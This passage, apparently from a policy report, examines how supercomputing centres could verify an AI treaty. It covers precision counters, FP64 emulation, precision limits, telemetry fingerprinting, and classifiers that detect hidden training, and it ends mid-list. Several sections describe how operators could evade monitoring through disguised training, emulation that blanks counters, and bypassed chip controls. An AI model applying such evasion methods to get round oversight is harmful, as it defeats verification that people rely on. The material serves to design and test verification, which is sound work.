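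Rounding can also make a simulation violate conservation laws. A closed system should not gain or lose energy or mass, but if most of the rounding errors go in the same direction, a simulated atmosphere can lose air over a century.

Some equations magnify small errors. Mathematicians call these equations ill-conditioned and measure the problem with a condition number. As a rule of thumb, a condition number of 10^10 means losing about ten digits of accuracy. That leaves about six of FP64's digits and none of FP32's roughly seven.

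Training tolerates much more rounding than simulation does. The program calculates each weight update from a small random batch of examples, so the update is an estimate, and its sampling error is usually much larger than the rounding error. Later batches also correct earlier mistakes. Many different sets of weights can make an equally good network, whereas a simulation is usually meant to produce one particular answer.

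Rounding can still erase small updates, as it did the warming in the climate example. Training programs commonly prevent this by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32 while doing nearly all the multiplication in 16 or 8 bits. Four-bit training is next, and chip makers already advertise speeds for it.

### Speed in each format

Accelerators have ordinary arithmetic units and matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia calls its matrix units tensor cores. The table gives each chip's peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, taken from Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications. Some of those specifications double the speeds to account for sparsity, and the table leaves out that doubling. The FP64 column gives the speed of whichever native unit is faster.

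| Chip | FP64 | FP32 | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | 16-bit speed divided by FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 15 |
| MI300A | 123 | 123 | 981 | 1,960 | None | 8 |
| Blackwell (Nvidia GB200) | 40 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 63 |
| Blackwell Ultra (Nvidia GB300) | 1.4 | 83 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,800 |
| Vera Rubin (Nvidia) | 33 | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 120 |

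A training program that could use only FP64 arithmetic would therefore run about 15 times slower than 16-bit training on an H100 and 8 times slower on an MI300A. Both slowdowns double when compared with 8-bit training. The weights would not need more memory, since the program could store them in 16 bits and convert each one just before using it. The true slowdown could be somewhat smaller, because chips doing 16-bit training are idle part of the time while data is fetched, and slower arithmetic would reduce that idle time.

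At the usual 40% of peak, a run of 10^24 FLOP in FP64 would take about 10 million H100-hours. It would take JUPITER 18 days instead of 29 hours, and El Capitan just over five days instead of 16 hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take JUPITER about five years and El Capitan 17 months. Using only FP64 would seriously hinder a frontier run, but a large public machine could still pass the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP within weeks.

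### Reading the counters

Accelerators contain hardware counters that record how busy each part of the chip is. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study a month of work on Perlmutter, NERSC's supercomputer. Monitoring software read the counters on every GPU every 10 seconds. Separate counters gave the share of clock cycles in which the ordinary FP16, FP32 and FP64 units and the tensor cores were each active. The readings carried no job numbers, so the team matched them to the scheduler's records by node and time.

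| Units in use | Jobs | Share of 75,703 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 33,675 | 44% |
| Tensor cores and FP64 | 13,721 | 18% |
| FP32 only | 4,485 | 6% |
| Tensor cores only | 4,463 | 6% |
| Tensor cores and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% |

The remaining 22% of jobs fell into other groups. These are shares of jobs, not of computing time, and 85% of the jobs used a single node.

Collecting this data probably takes few resources. Reading four counters every 10 seconds on Perlmutter's 7,168 GPUs produces about 250 million readings a day, or roughly 2 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Cankur and colleagues do not report how much the readings slow jobs down, but NERSC takes them continuously during normal work, so the slowdown is presumably tolerable. The data can have gaps, because a centre has to pause its collection when the tools programmers use to tune their code need the same counters. The study left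 out jobs from staff accounts, but a verifier should include them, since a centre's own staff could run a forbidden project.

#### A ceiling on training

The counters are most useful for setting an upper limit on how much training a job could have done. To calculate it, the verifier multiplies the share of time the tensor cores were active by their peak speed, the number of chips and the running time. Suppose a job used all of Perlmutter for 48 hours, the longest its queues allow, and the tensor cores were active 0.5% of the time, the level below which Cankur and colleagues ignored activity. Perlmutter's A100s peak at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the tensor cores could have done at most 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about a fifth of the Monitored Threshold.

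The verifier would need to include a similar ceiling for the ordinary units, then add up all the jobs that might belong to one run. For many simulation projects, the total would still be far too low to matter, so nobody would have to look at their code.

Sustained FP64 work is therefore good evidence that a job is not large-scale training. The evidence is weaker if a government is willing to train slowly in FP64, though such a run would occupy a large part of the machine for days or weeks.

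Low-precision work, on the other hand, is poor evidence that a job is training. At least 20,878 of the Perlmutter jobs, or 28%, used tensor cores, and a verifier who treated all of them as suspicious would have nearly 700 a day to investigate. Many could have been running trained networks or training small ones. Some may have involved no AI, because an A100's tensor cores can also multiply FP64 matrices, and the counter in the study does not separate the formats. Not knowing the format makes the ceiling much less useful on a GB300, whose tensor cores do six times as many operations per second in 4 bits as in 16. A verifier would want a separate counter for each format.

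The verifier also has to trust the readings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power draw if a state were trying to deceive the verifier. They suggest that temporary access to code would help the verifier learn what known programs look like. Precision counters are inside the chip and give more specific information than power draw, but the verifier reads them through software that the centre controls.

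### Why the sign is getting weaker

Scientists have been moving away from FP64 where they can. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts switched its main forecasts to FP32 in 2021 and used the time saved to add vertical levels to its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Popular molecular dynamics programs do most of their arithmetic in FP32 and keep only sensitive totals at higher precision. These methods avoid the problem in the climate example by using extra digits only where a small change would otherwise disappear.

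Other programs do most of a calculation in lower precision and then correct the result. In iterative refinement, a program computes an approximate solution to a large set of equations in 16 bits. It then calculates the error in FP64, solves for a correction in 16 bits, and repeats until the error is small enough. Most of the arithmetic runs on the same units as AI training and a little runs in FP64, so the job would fall in Perlmutter's group of jobs that use both tensor cores and FP64.

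#### 64-bit results from 8-bit units

The Ozaki method goes further and produces FP64-quality matrix products using only low-precision units. Its original form works like long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still multiply 1,234 by 5,678 by splitting the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The four small products, shifted into place and added, give exactly 7,006,652. The method splits each FP64 number in a matrix the same way, into slices that 8-bit units can handle.

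The number of products grows quickly with the number of slices. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, calculate that the slicing method needs 11 slices in FP8, and so 121 matrix multiplications if none is left out. Their newer version, Ozaki-II, needs 36. It works with remainders:

1. Scale the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other by powers of two, then drop the fractions, which leaves large whole numbers.
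2. Divide every number by each of a dozen or so divisors that share no common factor, and keep only the remainders.
3. Multiply the small matrices of remainders, separately for each divisor.
4. Find the one whole number within the permitted range that matches all the remainders, and undo the scaling.

For example, the method can calculate 17 × 23 using the divisors 7, 11 and 13. The remainders of 17 are 3, 6 and 4, and those of 23 are 2, 1 and 10. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 6 and 1. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 391, the right answer. In the FP8 version, each remainder is too big for one FP8 number, so the computer splits it in two and needs three multiplications per divisor. The 8-bit integer version needs only 14 multiplications in total.

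Dozens of low-precision multiplications can still be faster than one in FP64. Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, report speeds up to 2.3 times native FP64 on a GB200 and 13.2 times on an RTX Pro 6000, a chip with much weaker FP64 hardware. Their software uses the slicing method. It first checks the range of the numbers in both matrices, then chooses how many slices to use, and switches to native FP64 if emulation would be inaccurate or slow.

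The team works at Nvidia, which is adding the method to cuBLAS, its standard matrix library. Programs that call the library could then use emulation with little or no change to their code. A chemist might truthfully declare a 64-bit calculation while the counters showed the tensor cores processing 8-bit numbers.

The method still needs a little FP64 work to split the numbers and add the results, but *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) replaces this with ordinary integer operations and gets results identical to those of FP64 hardware. The FP64 counter could therefore read zero throughout a 64-bit calculation. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends both versions of the method to 4-bit units.

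#### How much science can use emulation

So far the method applies only to multiplying large, dense matrices, and most simulations mainly do other kinds of calculation. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, examined 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, including codes for fluid flow, molecular dynamics and neutron transport. They found that dense FP64 matrix multiplication was not the main work in ten of these, and they estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing.

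In their tests on a B200, a Blackwell chip, emulating FP64 using Ozaki-II with 8-bit integers was up to 4.9 times as fast as native FP64 for large matrices, but only about a third as fast for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. On a GB300, native FP64 reached 1.1 trillion operations per second, while the FP8 version reached 88 trillion. Emulation can need about three times as much memory in total.

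Ozaki-II can also lose accuracy. The team multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer each time. Ozaki-II's answer grew less accurate as the range of powers widened and eventually became badly wrong.

Świrydowicz and colleagues work for AMD, which plans to sell the MI430X, a chip with strong FP64 hardware, in 2027. They have as much reason to stress the limits of emulation as Nvidia's staff have to stress its successes. But the two sets of results are compatible, because emulation works well for large matrix multiplications and most simulations consist mainly of other operations. For now, emulation would probably confuse a verifier about only a minority of simulation jobs.

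Emulation could also help a verifier. Świrydowicz and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results from Ozaki-II on three different GPUs, while native FP64 results differed slightly. A verifier who re-ran a declared multiplication on another make of chip could therefore require an exact match.

#### Chips with little FP64

New hardware may weaken this sign more than emulation does. A GB300 has about one-thirtieth the FP64 speed of a GB200, and AMD's MI455X performs only 5 trillion FP64 operations per second. Chip makers can justify this partly because many simulations spend more time fetching data than calculating, so slower arithmetic doesn't necessarily slow them down.

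That argument has limits. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 kernels (sections of a program that run on the GPU) and projected how they would perform on newer chips. About 50 kernels that are now limited mainly by memory access would instead be limited by FP64 arithmetic on Vera Rubin, and about 100 would be on the MI455X. Scientists who get time on such machines will have a strong reason to rewrite their programs for lower precision, and those who can't rewrite them may use other machines.

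On a machine built from GB300s, a verifier should expect very little FP64 activity whatever the users are doing. So whether the counters could help on Argonne's planned Solstice depends partly on which version of the Blackwell chip it gets.

### Limiting precision by treaty

Article VII of the MIRI draft would let the technical body restrict the precision of chip operations "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". Scher and colleagues list this as one of several options, alongside limits on network speed and operations per second. Their commentary does not explain which formats to block, what the restriction would cost or how to enforce it.

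#### What to block

Allowing only FP64 would be needlessly strict. FP32 is no faster than FP64 on an H100 or an MI300A, so allowing it would not let a cheater train faster, and weather and molecular dynamics programs that use FP32 could keep running. Blocking everything below FP32 would still slow training by a factor of 15 on the H100 and 8 on the MI300A.

A rule against "formats below 32 bits" might allow training in a format called TF32. Programs store TF32 numbers in 32 bits, but the tensor cores use only about as many significant digits as in FP16 and run at half the 16-bit speed. Switching to TF32 would therefore only halve training speed, so the rule would need more careful wording.

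The block would also have to cover 8-bit integers. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits, so a program could split it into two 8-bit slices, as in the Ozaki method, and replace each FP16 multiplication with four integer ones. In theory, an H100 would then run at about half its normal 16-bit speed.

#### What it would cost science

A block on low-precision units would not have affected the roughly 44% of Perlmutter jobs that used only FP64. At least 28% used tensor cores, and most of those would probably have slowed down or failed. The damage would be much greater in France, where AI projects get most of the accelerator-hours. A block would also disrupt coupled workflows, even those that only run a trained network, because inference uses the same low-precision units as training. It would disrupt iterative refinement and emulated FP64 too, though neither needs to involve AI.

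Blocking low precision creates a problem for the future. On a GB300, it would leave scientists with 1.4 trillion native FP64 operations per second and remove the emulation meant to make up for that low rate.

#### Whether a chip can enforce it

A program chooses the number format with each instruction it sends to the chip. To enforce a limit, the chip or its firmware would have to block some instructions in a way the owner couldn't undo. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally removed the limit in a test driver, and miners later found other ways around it.

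A government would be a more capable opponent than cryptocurrency miners. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass monitoring built into current chips. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. Manufacturers could instead make chips without low-precision matrix units, so that there would be nothing to unlock. But centres would have to buy new hardware, and few want a supercomputer that cannot run AI.

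Until secure controls exist, monitoring low-precision computing would be more practical than blocking it. The centre would leave every numerical format available, and the verifier would ask questions when the upper bound on a project's possible training compute passed 10^22 FLOP. Scientists could keep using low precision, and the verifier would need only trustworthy counters rather than tamper-proof controls.

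#### Where a block would make sense

The draft lets the technical body set different rules for different facilities, depending on how likely each facility is to run AI and how sensitive it is. A precision limit would suit only some facilities.

| Machine | Effect of blocking formats below FP32 | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly simulation, on H100s or MI300As | Training runs 8 to 15 times slower; most simulations carry on | Yes, as an extra safeguard |
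| Shared by simulation and AI users | Most permitted AI becomes impractical | Only on a separate group of nodes |
| Built from GB300s | Training runs about 30 times slower; FP64 simulation loses emulation | No |
| Built mainly for AI, such as the AI Factories | The machine loses its purpose | No |

A shared centre could set aside a group of nodes for projects that declare they will not change any model's weights. Those nodes would block low-precision arithmetic, and in return their users would face fewer checks. Projects that need AI would run on the other nodes, under full monitoring. The centre would lose some flexibility, because it could not move AI jobs onto idle simulation nodes and would have to run any workflow that combines simulation with AI entirely on the monitored nodes.

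The best candidates for a block are machines whose jobs inspectors may never see, such as those that run nuclear weapons codes. Even with a block, El Capitan, one such machine, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over five days, so a verifier would also need some assurance about how the machine's time is used.

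## Recognising applications from the telemetry that centres already collect

Precision counters show what kind of arithmetic a job does. The job's power draw, memory use and traffic rise and fall in a pattern that depends on the program, and identifying a program from that pattern is called fingerprinting. It appeals to verifiers because nobody has to read the user's code or data, and many centres already record some of these measurements.

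### What the records contain

The scheduler records who submitted each job, the command that started it, the nodes it used, and when it began and ended. Other software measures the accelerators' activity, memory use, temperature and power, while counters on the network and file system track how much data passes through them. Centres use these records to bill projects, find faulty hardware and advise users whose jobs leave accelerators idle.

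Commercial cloud providers keep similar records. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to work out what a regulator could learn.

| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
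| Cluster | Power, traffic between nodes | Yes | By changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node | Accelerator activity, memory traffic | Some do | By changing the program, probably at a cost in speed |
| Program | Code, data, settings | No | Unclear |

Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably recognise large-scale training from its billing, cluster and node records. They expect such training to use tens of thousands of accelerators, with steady activity, regular traffic between nodes and little traffic to the internet. To learn what data a model trained on, the provider would need the customer's files, or new techniques that prove facts about a job without revealing the rest.

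The number of accelerators is the easiest of these signs to check. It works well for the frontier training that Heim and colleagues had in mind, but badly at the limits in the MIRI draft, because some scientific jobs use more accelerators than a training run needs to reach those limits. A thousand H100s can reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, while the Recycler, the plasma project on Frontier, used more than 4,000 accelerators in one job. On a shared supercomputer, a verifier would have to rely mostly on the other signs.

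Public centres may also keep fewer records than cloud providers do. Weakley, Michael and colleagues sent a survey to an estimated 300 or more institutions for *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* and got 11 replies. Eight of the 11 tracked how busy their GPUs were, mostly with scripts they had written themselves. The sample is too small to show much about centres in general, but it suggests that a treaty could not assume a standard set of records.

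When a job ends on the team's own system at Indiana University, a script saves how long each process kept the GPU active and the most memory it used. These figures are enough to spot waste, but they don't show how usage changed during the job. The database field also cuts off anything beyond 65,535 characters. Few jobs have hit that limit so far, but the most likely to do so are long jobs on many nodes, which a verifier would most want to see.

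### How simulation and training differ

A grid simulation exchanges fairly little border data at each step. If a node holds a block of 500 × 500 × 500 cells, with ten 8-byte values in each, the outer layer on one face is 20 megabytes. The node therefore sends about 120 megabytes per step to its six neighbours.

Training moves far more data per cycle than a simulation does per step. If every node has its own copy of the model, the nodes must combine a gradient, the number used to update a weight, for every weight. A model with 7 billion weights has 14 gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits. With the usual methods, each node sends nearly twice that, or about 28 gigabytes, in every cycle. But a simulation may complete many steps during one training cycle, so the average traffic can be similar.

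To tell training from simulation, a verifier would need the size and timing of transfers between nodes as well as a map of which nodes communicate. Training software often combines gradients by passing pieces around a ring, so each node sends data only to the next one. On the map, this can look like an exchange between neighbours. Some simulations, however, communicate across the whole machine. For example, many molecular dynamics programs calculate long-range electrical forces with a Fourier transform, which requires each node to swap data with many others.

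File traffic is a weaker sign, because simulations and training runs both write large files of constant size on a regular schedule. Simulations save snapshots of their cells or atoms, both for scientists to study and for restarting after a crash. Training runs save the model's weights, usually with other numbers needed to resume, which together take around 14 bytes per weight in a common setup. A 7-billion-weight model would therefore write roughly 100 gigabytes each time. Once a verifier knows that a job is training, the file size gives a rough estimate of the number of weights.

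#### One job in detail

*Plenty of Room in the Middle*, a study of a Princeton University cluster, includes a recording of a 16-GPU job that was probably AI training. The job repeated a seven-second pattern for 12 hours with almost no variation. In each cycle, the network ran at full speed for about two seconds and the GPUs were idle for about one. Memory use stayed at 50%. The job was small. At 40% of peak performance, 16 A100s would reach less than 1% of the Monitored Threshold in 12 hours.

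The Princeton team could see this rhythm because it took readings ten times a second. Perlmutter's system takes one every 10 seconds, so its readings would either blur the seven-second cycle or show a false one of about 23 seconds. A centre could take faster readings with little overhead. The Princeton software used about 0.9% of one processor core per node and stored 1.5 gigabytes per node per day, which would come to 2.7 terabytes a day across Perlmutter's 1,792 GPU nodes.

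A regular rhythm does not prove that a job is training a model, since simulations also repeat the same step. The study describes only three multi-GPU jobs in detail, and only seven of its 7,399 jobs used more than one node, so it is weak evidence about what large jobs look like.

#### Steadiness across many jobs

Much more data exists on how steadily jobs use their GPUs. In *Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter*, Cankur, Austin and Bhatele (2025) compared average with peak GPU activity for each of 345,154 jobs from late 2023. In machine-learning jobs, the average clustered around 80% of the peak. In other jobs it clustered around 10%, because their GPUs worked in bursts. Both groups spread widely around those values, so a verifier could not classify a single job this way.

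The labels are also doubtful. The team counted a job as machine learning if the command that started it contained one of 18 keywords, such as "pytorch", "epoch" or "detection". A physicist looking for particles might well use "detection", and anyone training a model in secret would avoid all 18 keywords.

Cankur and colleagues also kept only jobs that the scheduler listed as completed. That is sensible for a study of normal use, but a verifier should not use this filter, because the scheduler may list the separate jobs of a long training run as timed out. At Princeton, 34% of all jobs timed out, some of them on purpose.

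### Matching a job to known programs

The best-known public test of fingerprinting is a competition built on records from MIT's SuperCloud cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 jobs with 26 versions of common neural networks, so they knew what each job was. Their most accurate method works as follows:

1. Take 60 seconds of readings from one GPU. Seven sensors cover its activity, memory, temperature and power, with 540 readings from each, or 3,780 numbers in all.
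2. Reduce these to 28 numbers, which measure how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair of sensors rises and falls together.
3. Give the 28 numbers and the correct label for most of the recordings to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer.
4. Ask the forest to label the remaining recordings.

The forest identified the right network 93% of the time from readings taken in the middle of each job, and 82% of the time from readings taken in the first minute. The first-minute figure is probably lower because many programs start by loading data in much the same way. A neural network given the full sequence of measurements was about as accurate as the forest, at 92% for the middle of the job.

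These figures may be too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, and the dataset treats each GPU's recording as a separate example, giving about 18,000 examples from 3,430 jobs. If the team split the examples at random, some of those used to test the forest would have come from the same jobs as its training examples.

A larger problem is that people have cited this dataset as evidence that telemetry can identify AI training, although every labelled job in it was a neural network. A later team reached 95% accuracy on the dataset, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this as accuracy "in identifying AI training". But the classifier learned to tell an image network from a small language model, using data that included no climate models or molecular simulations. The result shows that telemetry can contain a lot of detail about a program, but it doesn't provide an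 error rate for separating AI from science.

### Using power alone

Power is attractive because a verifier could measure it outside the computer, without trusting the centre's software. Heim and colleagues cite two early studies, by Copos and Peisert (2020) and by Köhler and colleagues (2021), that recognised computing jobs from power draw with accuracy similar to the MIT results. Karimi and colleagues (2024) then worked with ordinary jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. They grouped more than 60,000 jobs by the shape of their power curves and trained a classifier to assign each new job to one of the groups or to none. However, several programs can produce the same shape, so a job's group does not necessarily identify its program.

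Ansari argues that power alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, because all of them can keep a large machine busy for days. This is an engineering judgement rather than an experimental result. Ansari found no published study of how often such a check would raise false alarms, though researchers have since tested classifiers designed for treaty checks. The judgement is compatible with the earlier successes, because picking a program from a short list, when each one has already been recorded on the same machine, is much easier than interpreting an unfamiliar power curve.

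Newer work shows that power data contain a lot of detail, which an analysis can easily discard. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 programs, including simulations, neural networks and mixtures of the two. On AMD's MI300X, two of these programs had power curves that are easy to tell apart. A language model answering questions repeatedly pushed the chip above its rated power, while a materials code called LSMS left the GPU nearly idle most of the time, at about 170 watts, with occasional large spikes.

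But Minos is meant to help centres choose power-saving settings, so it groups programs that respond to those settings in similar ways. It keeps the readings above half the chip's rated power and counts what share falls into each narrow band. Two programs with the same shares look identical, even if one pulses every seven seconds and the other every minute. Some of the resulting groups contain programs from different fields. A centre can usefully apply one setting to such a group, but cannot tell from a job's group whether the job is AI. The reported average error of 4% is for predicting a program's power use, not for identifying the program.

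Centres can also change a program's power curve. Alps, for example, caps the power of each chip, so a fingerprint recorded under one cap might not match the same program running under another.

### Why ordinary jobs are harder

Many programs on a working supercomputer are unfamiliar to the staff as well as to a classifier. Weakley and colleagues found 645 different programs in the GPU jobs on Indiana's two machines, and users had installed about two-thirds of them. A panel of experts used the programs' names and locations and the projects' written descriptions to decide which programs belonged to AI projects, and put 53% in that group. Names alone would not have been enough, because over 99% of the AI running time came from programs listed as Python, which scientists also use for other work.

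A classifier like the one in the MIT test has no such context. It assigns one of 26 network names to every job, so it will always mislabel a new program. A verifier would need a classifier that can label jobs "unknown", as the one for Summit can, and staff to investigate those jobs. New chips and training methods also change the patterns, so the reference recordings would need regular updates.

Sorting jobs by what limits their speed doesn't require a list of programs, but it reveals less. The study of 75,703 Perlmutter jobs described in the previous section found that 81% were memory-bound, meaning their speed depended more on fetching data than on calculating. Well-tuned training of a large model is usually limited by calculation, so large-scale training is a less likely explanation for many of these jobs. It is still possible, because badly tuned training can be memory-bound too. Running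 a finished language model is also often memory-bound.

Even a small error rate would create a lot of work. A classifier that separated AI jobs from others with 95% accuracy would mislabel about 3,800 of those Perlmutter jobs in a month, or more than 120 a day. A verifier could cut that number sharply by first ignoring projects too small to reach the Monitored Threshold.

None of the users in these studies had a reason to disguise their work. Heim and colleagues expect that someone who did could change a program's pattern, for example by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient methods. They suggest that the lost speed might make disguise too expensive for a frontier run costing tens of millions of dollars. That argument is much weaker for a run of 10^24 FLOP on a large public machine, because JUPITER would need 58 hours instead of 29 if the disguise halved the speed of training.

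### Comparing a job with its declaration

Fingerprinting is more likely to work when the verifier has a specific claim to check. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what a large job will do. The provider would compare the telemetry with earlier recordings from the same hardware and follow up if the match was uncertain. This would suit science because many groups run the same program for years. A climate group could record a short reference run, and its later jobs should show a similar rhythm, memory use and traffic pattern. A finer grid or a new version of the program would change all three, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask the group what had changed, not evidence of cheating.

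For coupled workflows, the centre would have to keep separate readings for each accelerator. The Recycler trained its network on only 32 of 1,056 nodes, so an average over the whole job would hide those nodes' readings.

The same records could help a verifier add up a training run that someone has split into many jobs. If one job stops and another starts with the same seven-second cycle, the same memory use and saved files of the same size, the second is probably a continuation of the first, even if it runs under a different account. The verifier could link the two jobs without knowing what the program is.

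## Tests of classifiers built to check AI agreements

The fingerprinting studies described so far used programs whose owners had no reason to hide them. In 2026, researchers began testing methods meant for treaty checks, where a machine's operator may be lying about what it runs. Two experiments taught a classifier to recognise AI training. A third recorded the work an operator had declared and looked for anything else.

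### Two classifiers that recognise training

Nvidia's GPUs report their own activity, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic with the rest of the computer. These readings contain none of the user's code or data, and taking them does not noticeably slow a job. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine such readings, taken once a second, are enough to tell that a GPU is training a model. Rahman works at MIRI, and the paper lists MIRI's draft agreement among the proposals that would need such a check.

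The pair made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither. The runs were short, averaging about five GPU-minutes each. The method cuts each recording into 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, like the one in the MIT test, then classifies each window as training or not.

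The forest correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs it had not seen. It recognised 98.9% of the windows recorded during AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When all recordings from one GPU model were left out of its training data, its accuracy on that model was still above 99%. But every run used a single node with Nvidia chips, whereas Frontier, LUMI and El Capitan use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's.

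The readings also pass through software that the machine's owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads.

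The classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI, and then whether the AI is training or running inference. It relies mostly on the balance of slow and fast variation in the current. On language models it had not seen, it chose correctly among the three classes 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256, so a verifier could use a much slower meter.

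The probe would be harder to install on many supercomputers. This H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable, which the probe could clamp onto. Chips such as the GH200 and MI300A sit on the node's circuit board and have no such cable.

#### Why the weight update is visible

During the forward and backward passes, a GPU does a huge number of multiplications and draws a lot of power. During the weight update, it reads each weight, its gradient and usually some running averages from memory, does only a little arithmetic and writes the results back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this step, leaving most of the arithmetic units idle and causing a brief dip in current.

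If updating a model with 8 billion weights moves 14 bytes per weight, an H200 needs at least 23 milliseconds to move the full 112 gigabytes. The chip could do more than 2 × 10^13 16-bit operations in that time, but the update needs only about 10^11. Inference has no such step, so this dip in arithmetic is a good way to tell training from inference.

Alternation between heavy calculation and stretches limited by memory may be less useful for telling training from simulation, because many simulations also alternate this way. Neither experiment tested whether the memory-limited stretches in simulations look like weight updates.

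Both classifiers also caught most of the training that the researchers had disguised, but for some unfamiliar disguises detection could fall below half.

### How much science the tests included

None of these three tests lists a production climate, chemistry or physics code among its workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's 185 non-AI runs included 65 of scientific kernels, such as Fourier transforms and a calculation of the attraction among many bodies. The rest included cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads were an idle chip and 24 short, looped routines, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* lists only neural networks.

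Short routines are a reasonable starting point for tests, because simulations are built from Fourier transforms and matrix operations. But a real simulation runs many routines in sequence, and the classifiers respond to the resulting pattern. A climate model might calculate air movement, exchange border values with other nodes, calculate radiation and occasionally save a file. The electrical current drawn would rise and fall at every step, perhaps about as often as in AI training.

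Jain and colleagues recorded the power use of production codes for Minos, a system that groups programs by how much power they draw. LAMMPS, a popular molecular dynamics program, fell into the same broad group as the training of an image network, although the two were the least alike in that group. When the team added a new language model running inference, its closest match was MILC, a code for the physics of quarks. MILC changed groups when the team gave it a larger problem. These results show that the level of power alone is a poor guide for telling AI from scientific computing, but they don't show that the newer classifiers would fail, because Minos ignores the timing of power changes.

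Classifiers that rely on timing alone can mistake other workloads for training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole facility and searched its readings for the power cycle of training, which repeats about once a second. When nothing was done to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The team then tested three classifiers on five simulated loads that trained no model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle. Every classifier flagged every load as training at least 97% of the time. A scientific simulation that takes one step a second and pauses to exchange data could easily produce such a cycle.

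### The arithmetic of false alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 3.06% of innocent windows. If a classifier flagged innocent jobs at the same rate, a centre that ran 50,000 jobs with no training in them would get about 1,530 false alarms. Perlmutter runs roughly that many jobs in three weeks, so its staff would have to investigate more than 70 false alarms a day.

If ten more jobs belonged to a banned training run and the classifier caught them all, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. The share was much higher in the experiment, where 97% of the flagged windows showed training, because 62% of the experiment's runs were training.

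The error rate for jobs can differ from the rate for windows, however. A one-hour job contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If errors occurred at random across windows and a single flag raised an alarm, about 98% of innocent one-hour jobs would raise one. If the verifier instead required most of a job's windows to be flagged, almost no innocent jobs would raise an alarm.

Errors probably concentrate in certain codes, because a code that resembles training is likely to be flagged in window after window. The number of false alarms at a centre would then depend mainly on which codes its scientists use. The 3.06% error rate covers inference and non-AI work together, with nearly twice as many inference runs as non-AI runs, so it does not measure the error rate for scientific computing alone.

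Sixty-five scientific runs are too few to show that the classifier's false-alarm rate is low. Even if it had made no mistakes on them, the true rate for similar work could still be as high as 4.5%, at 95% confidence. Keeping false alarms to ten in 50,000 jobs would require a rate of 0.02%, and showing that would take about 15,000 varied jobs without an error.

A verifier could reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging a job, but it would then miss more real training. If it left the threshold unchanged, auditors would have to sort the false alarms from the correct ones.

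### Checking against declared work

A verifier can use a classifier trained on examples to judge whether a workload looks like AI training, or can check whether the workload looks like what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart described both approaches in 2024. The second approach needs no examples of banned work, so the verifier does not have to anticipate every way an operator might disguise it.

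Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one H200 with an external current probe. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle chip. The check works as follows:

1. Record the declared work and cut the recording into five-second windows.
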